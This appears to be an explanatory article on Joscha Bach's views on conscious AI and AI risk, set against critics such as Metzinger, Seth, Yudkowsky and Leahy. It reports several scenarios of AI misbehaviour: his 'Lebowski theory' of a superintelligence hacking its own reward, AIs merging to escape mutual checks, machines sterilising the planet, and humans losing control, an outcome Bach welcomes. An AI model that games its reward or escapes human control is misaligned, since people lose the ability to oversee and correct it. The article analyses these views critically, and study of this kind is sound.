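So far the institute has mainly published plans. The white paper's summary sets out a research agenda but reports no experimental results, and Fitz presents his work as a proposal. In May 2026 the institute held a three-day meeting in Berkeley, which CIMC's *MC0001* describes as the first coordinated conference on how to build conscious artificial systems.

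### Metzinger's objection

In his 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer on an enormous scale.

Bach replied to Metzinger's concern in the 2023 Fridman interview. He said that pain is a learning signal that one part of the brain sends to another to improve its performance. Sometimes the sender has no information about how the receiver could improve, so it keeps strengthening the signal without any improvement. Bach thinks this is what suffering typically is. He said that an experienced monk can learn to reach the level of the mind that produces the signal and change it. He expected a superhuman AI to gain the same control over itself and not to suffer for long.

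He conceded that a period that looks short to people might be much longer for a machine that runs faster. Another weakness is that his reply depends on the AI being able to change how its own mind works. Developers have good reasons to prevent that, since a system that can switch off its pain can probably switch off other signals they rely on. The reply also covers only superhuman AI. Bach proposed to build small, cat-like experimental systems first, and these would have no such control, so his answer does little to show that the early experiments would be free of suffering.

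### The case for biology

Other critics doubt that such machines would feel anything. In a January 2026 essay, Seth argued that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. A computer program can move to another machine unchanged, but what a neuron does is closely tied to keeping itself alive. Seth has pointed out that some neurons fire partly to clear waste from the brain, so a silicon replacement that only passed on signals would not do everything the neuron does. If consciousness depends on processes like these, Bach is wrong to assume that the right computation is enough.

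Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi went further in Nature in 2026. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, they concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. They argued that intelligence and consciousness differ, that computational functionalism faces serious challenges, and that some theories tie consciousness to what a system is made of. One of these, Tononi's own, holds that consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system, so even if a brain and a conventional chip ran the same computation, only the brain would be conscious.

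Bach accepts that intelligence and consciousness are distinct, as his Waymo example shows, so pointing out the distinction doesn't count against him. He also agrees with Seth that living things organise themselves in ways that today's computers do not. They disagree about whether a simulated colony of cells that organised itself in the right way would have everything it needed to be conscious.

Steve Fleming, who studies how people monitor their own minds (metacognition), thinks the Nature article rules out machine consciousness by definition. Its notion of intelligence covers performing any function, so anything researchers measure in an AI counts as intelligence rather than evidence of consciousness. Researchers have made progress on human consciousness by comparing conscious with unconscious processing and identifying functions that accompany conscious processing, such as metacognition.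 Fleming thinks whether these functions need biology is an empirical question. If some do, he adds, engineers might still reproduce the relevant biology in silicon.

This supports Bach's method more than his conclusion. Second-order perception is close to metacognition, so Fleming gives the institute a reason to look for it in machines, but he doesn't claim that finding it would prove that a machine feels anything. He also suggests that moral status might depend on biological features such as frailty and the need to keep oneself alive, in which case a machine could have everything people associate with consciousness and still lack moral status. Bach would find that hard to accept, since he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that what he cares about is other conscious agents.

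## How dangerous has he said AI is?

Bach has warned about AI since at least 2018, but he thinks it is unlikely to wipe out humanity. He is much more pessimistic about industrial civilisation, which he expects to fail with or without AI. This pessimism is one of his main reasons for wanting people to build AI.

### Locusts

Bach compared people to locusts on two podcasts in 2021 and again in 2023, when Michaël Trazzi interviewed him for The Inside View. Locusts start out as harmless grasshoppers. As he tells it, once enough of them begin to breed fast and strip the land, the rest have to join in or go without, although all of them end up worse off. He thinks people are in the same position, because a country that decides to consume less will fall behind those that don't.

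On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), Bach said that people were smart enough to see that they were swarming but not smart enough to stop. Aguirre, a physicist, replied that there was no serious technical obstacle to a sustainable civilisation and that people only had to get their act together. Bach said that this was the actual difficulty, since no individual can change everyone else's incentives. Aguirre also pointed out that solar power had become cheaper than fossil fuels, so the selfish choice was sometimes also the right one. This is a weakness in the comparison with locusts, which can't invent a new source of food.

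On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Bach added that some damage, such as climate change, shows up generations later and keeps growing after people stop causing it. He thought a crash was more likely than a last-minute escape, though extinction was probably not near. When Trazzi asked, explicitly leaving AI out, how likely it was that half of humanity would die within 50 years, Bach answered, "I cannot put any numbers on this."

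Bach told Fridman that if humanity continues, it will be because of AI. He told Trazzi that people could act more coherently by asking an AI how each decision would affect the whole species. But by his own account, the locusts' problem is incentives. A locust that knows where the swarm is heading still does better by eating, so AI would have to change people's incentives as well as inform them.

### Warnings from 2018 and 2021

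Answering audience questions after his 2018 congress talk, Bach said it would be difficult to "rein in the machines". He was most worried about AI in the hands of institutions that play what he called a short game. He said a trading system that could model every person on Earth might manipulate the economy so badly that hundreds of millions of people died. He thought this much more dangerous than AI-controlled weapons, because the financial system allocates society's resources.

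In the same talk he presented the "Lebowski theory", named after the idle hero of a Coen brothers film. It holds that no superintelligent system will do anything harder than hacking its own reward function. A monk who learns to produce bliss by meditation no longer needs a career or a family, and an AI that can alter its own reward might likewise stop working for people. Bach presented this as a problem for anyone who wants a superhuman AI to be useful. It could also be reassuring, because an AI that can satisfy itself has less reason to conquer anything. But such a system could still do a lot of harm before it stopped working, or seize resources to protect its reward.

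He was more pessimistic when speaking with the Future of Life Institute. He said that if people build something smarter than themselves that isn't already aligned with them, they probably can't align it later. He wondered whether machines might do better by sterilising the planet and covering it with solar cells. He said an AI that "doesn't really need us" was "one of the big dangers", and he did not know how to solve the problem.

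In the 2021 Fridman interview, by contrast, he was "quite optimistic" about AI that finds patterns and acts on goals people give it, as long as those people have the right incentives. Fridman had asked about autonomous weapons, and Bach replied that a bureaucracy can already use automatic criteria to put someone on a kill list, without AI and with no way for the person to get off the list. He blamed automation and the people in command. He explicitly excluded systems that set their own goals from his optimism, so it doesn't contradict his other warning that year.

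### His estimate in 2023

Bach told Trazzi that AGI would probably have a good outcome, though he thought clear predictions were hard. He called a disaster that destroyed life on Earth and left nothing behind extremely unlikely. He said an AGI deliberately wiping out humanity was "possible, but it's not super likely".

Trazzi also passed on a listener's question about the probability of doom. Bach said it was one, given enough time. When Trazzi narrowed the question to a hundred years, Bach gave no figure. He doubted that the limit made a difference, because even in the best case people would gradually evolve into something that people today wouldn't care about. So a "good outcome" in his sense does not require humans to stay in charge or keep anything like their present form. A reader who thinks replacing humanity would be a catastrophe could accept all his predictions and still conclude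 that AI is very dangerous.

Bach told Fridman that he took Yudkowsky's case that AI will kill everyone "quite seriously" and that the usual counterarguments did not convince him. He thought large-scale disasters were possible if machines controlled processes that life on Earth depends on and people could no longer intervene. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about values. He said Yudkowsky was attached to a narrow human aesthetic, whereas Bach cared about life and consciousness as a whole.

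### The case for going ahead

Bach never set out his reasoning as a list, but his two long interviews of 2023 contain an argument with roughly these steps:

1. What matters most is that agency and consciousness continue and become richer. Humans are one temporary form of them.
2. Technological civilisation may not last many more decades, so a long halt could cost humanity its only chance to build AI.
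3. A halt would require drastic limits on hardware, and rivals would have strong reasons to evade them.
4. Advanced AIs would tend to merge into one, so people cannot rely on competing AIs to keep each other in check.
5. AI should therefore be aligned with the longest game, meaning action on the longest possible time horizon, because present human wishes are short-sighted.
6. A conscious AI is more likely to value other conscious beings.

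He concluded that people should keep building AI, and that some should work on conscious AI that can see for itself why it should cooperate.

Bach's claim that AIs could merge separates him from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up AI. As Bach understood it, its supporters expect many AIs to keep each other in check, much as companies and governments do. He told one of the movement's main thinkers that this position was beautiful but that he suspected it was wrong. He told Fridman that AIs have no separate bodies, so two that met could agree to combine into one at least as good as the better of them. In 2021 he had similarly said that a mind that could be everywhere at once had no obvious reason to want rivals. He thought people would be better off with several limited AIs that they could switch off without everything breaking down.

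Merging may be harder than he suggests, because each AI would have to verify the other's goals, and two AIs with incompatible goals might both lose by compromising. But if he is even partly right, competition between AIs is a poor safeguard.

### Would the longest game include people?

Bach's example of a short game is cancer, which thrives for a while and then dies with the body it has destroyed. He explains the appeal of longer games through the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each in every round they both cooperate. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 points in that round, but the partner never cooperates again and both then get 1 point a round. Betrayal earns more than cooperation in a single round, but over ten rounds, betraying at the start earns 14 points and cooperating throughout earns 30. Players who know which round is the last are tempted to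 betray each other in it, so Bach asks people to imagine facing each other for eternity.

These numbers are only illustrative. The reasoning depends on the partner's ability to retaliate, which makes cooperation the better strategy. If one player is a superhuman AI that can take what it wants from people every time, betrayal earns it 5 points in every round, or 50 in ten, so a longer game makes betrayal more attractive.

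Bach answers that the AI would cooperate because it had worked out that this was right, not as part of a bargain. He thinks that minds with full knowledge of themselves and control over their own values would arrive at much the same outlook, whether they began as Yudkowsky, Trazzi or himself. This is a large assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Bach's own Lebowski theory suggests that a mind with control over its values might just reward itself. If some minds opted out like this, the ones left would be those that wanted to persist, and they would not necessarily be kind to humans.

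Consciousness wouldn't guarantee that an AI treats people well either. Bach told Fridman that an AI would probably have to regard consciousness as important before it would see him as worth cooperating with. That is plausible, but people are conscious and have often treated other conscious beings terribly. Bach himself brought up Genghis Khan, whose wars killed enormous numbers of people and who left many descendants. He told Trazzi only that an AI able to love people "might decide to keep us around".

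The idea of the longest game also leaves out the more ordinary problem that a robot with an admirable view of the far future could still misunderstand a request. Trazzi asked whether it would be good enough to have a robot that fetched coffee without breaking a vase or killing a baby on the way. Bach did not answer and went on to talk about political systems.

### Photosynthesis and delay

To show what a halt might prevent, Bach asked Trazzi to imagine a bacterium clever enough to foresee photosynthesis. It might want to delay photosynthesis for a few billion years, because many of its kind would lose their place. But without photosynthesis there would be no animals and no people. When he spoke to Fridman, he instead used the example of fungi that wanted to regulate photosynthesis. The biology is imprecise, since fungi and plants came long after the microbes that first filled the air with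 oxygen, but he is still right that a change can be bad for existing forms of life and make the living world far richer.

Trazzi objected that the bacteria would not press the button if they had a 10% chance of becoming something better and a 90% chance of dying. Bach responded with a story about the forest in *The Lord of the Rings* and did not dispute the odds. The analogy can't be used to estimate them, because people are among the results of photosynthesis, and no one is around to describe transitions that left no descendants. Unlike people, the microbes also had no plans or children to care about, as far as anyone knows.

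Bach's general claim about delay is weaker. When Trazzi said that Yudkowsky only wanted time to build AI safely, Bach asked, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as an example, since people held back from nuclear war. Bach replied that nobody had wanted the war, so nobody had delayed it.

Thalidomide is a better example of a delay that helped. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of the sedative because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. During the delay, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects, and the United States escaped most of the harm. Bach likes to use the FDA as an example of regulation gone wrong. A pause in AI would likewise have to give researchers time to learn something they could use, and it would fail if others went ahead with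 something that endangered everyone.

Bach's argument on that last condition is stronger. He told Trazzi that AGI might arrive any day or take 80 years, though he leaned towards the next few years. He thought someone might build it by combining language models that were already public, so a real halt might mean banning powerful chips and giving up existing technology. If researchers then turned to methods that needed less computing power, the result might be even harder to control. He also expected work to continue in countries such as Russia and Iran.

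This shows that a complete and lasting ban would be very hard to enforce. Trazzi was asking only for "some amount of slowing down", and Bach answered that AI research was still too slow. How much harm a modest delay would do depends largely on his forecast for civilisation. Waiting is dangerous if civilisation has only a few decades left, but a few extra years would do little harm if Aguirre is right that the problems are solvable.

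### Regulation

Bach accepts some regulation. He argued that cars and the internet became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and passed laws against specific harms. He thought it would be "somewhat surprising" if AI were the first technology for which this didn't work. This approach depends on early failures being small enough for people to survive and learn from, and Yudkowsky disputes that they will be.

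He criticised a proposed European rule against using AI to model emotions, because the same ability could help psychologists or let people monitor their own state of mind. He also argued that a company with a "red team", which looks for ways a product could do harm, needs a "green team" to look for benefits lost through too much caution. When Trazzi asked how much of the money spent on AI should go to safety, he compared safety funding to spending half of Hollywood's budget on making films harmless.

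Trazzi pressed Bach on whether a chatbot should help someone design a virus. Bach replied that the relevant papers were already public and that the hard part was the laboratory work. He was speaking of 2023 models, whose answers he considered worse than the papers, so his argument gets weaker as models improve. But he accepted that openness was a bad idea for research on pathogens.

Bach most wanted a rule that every law must state in advance what it should achieve and lapse if it fails. He had proposed the same thing to Fridman in 2021, so his dislike of AI regulation in 2023 fits an older complaint about lawmaking.

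### Leahy's charge and the use of fear

Earlier in 2023, Bach had debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Trazzi thought Bach had not really answered one of Leahy's points and read it out to Bach. Leahy had agreed that it would be good if everyone had an AGI that shared human values, but said that this would not happen by magic and that Bach would die unless somebody worked out how to do it.

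Bach replied that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. This doesn't answer most of the charge, because someone can accept their own death and still object to everyone dying at once. He gave a better answer when he agreed that good AGI would not happen by magic, but said he thought plenty of people were already worrying about safety and almost nobody was studying how an AI could come to share purposes with humans. He called this the most important AI safety research in the world, and wanted it to start with small, cat-like systems, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology. Leahy also thought safety work was necessary, but he and Bach disagreed about what that work should be.

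They also disagreed about where values come from. Bach understood Leahy to be saying that he simply preferred that he and his mother should not die. Bach objected that people can change their preferences, as parents do when they make themselves want to take a child to the dentist. Trazzi thought Bach had misread Leahy, and that Leahy was using such preferences to test moral theories, so any theory that would sacrifice his mother had to be wrong. Trazzi then offered Bach $10 for his dog's life, with all memory of the dog erased. Bach refused without giving a reason, which suggests that he also makes some moral judgements without first having a theory to justify them.

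Trazzi also objected that fear is useful because it leads people to work on a real danger, while false optimism leaves that work undone. Bach said that people can choose their emotions and should choose those that help. He added that frightening people is a way to control them. Trazzi pointed out that optimism can influence people too, and that far more money was going into advancing AI than slowing it down. Their views on fear were closer than they sounded, because fear can be one of the emotions that help if the danger is large enough.

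### The "longtermist doomer"

In 2022, Trazzi made a joke chart that sorted people by when they expected AGI and whether they thought it would turn out well. He put Bach near Yudkowsky. In 2023, Bach moved himself to a place between Nielsen and Roon, among those who expected a good outcome.

The chart is weak evidence that Bach changed his mind, because it was Trazzi's guess. Trazzi said he had heard Bach speak for perhaps an hour and didn't know much about his views. Bach had also objected at the time, calling himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". In 2023 he explained that he was a doomer in the sense that he expected smarter and more conscious beings to take over many human decisions, and to decide better. Trazzi's next chart put him in a far corner, and another gave him his own axis for caring about artificial sentience. That one was probably the most accurate of the three,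 because the original had no place for someone who expected humans to lose control and welcomed it.

His tone changed between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 he called an AI that did not need people a big danger, and in 2023 he told Trazzi, "I don't know why I should be afraid of AGI." But in the same interview he said, as he had in 2021, that the AIs people were building were golems, which might be hard to stop if someone gave them the wrong instructions. He also still feared that AIs might fight each other and humans before they understood why they should cooperate. He gave no probability in 2018, 2021 or 2023, so there are no numerical estimates to compare.

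In 2018 Bach warned most about AI in the service of short-sighted institutions, but by 2023 he warned most about a future in which nobody had built a conscious AI. By then there was also a public campaign to halt AI, and he spent much of his time arguing against it. He told Trazzi that people should set up "an AI consciousness initiative", and the institute he later founded does that kind of work. This suggests that his priorities have stayed the same since 2023, but it gives little indication of whether he now thinks AI is more or less dangerous.
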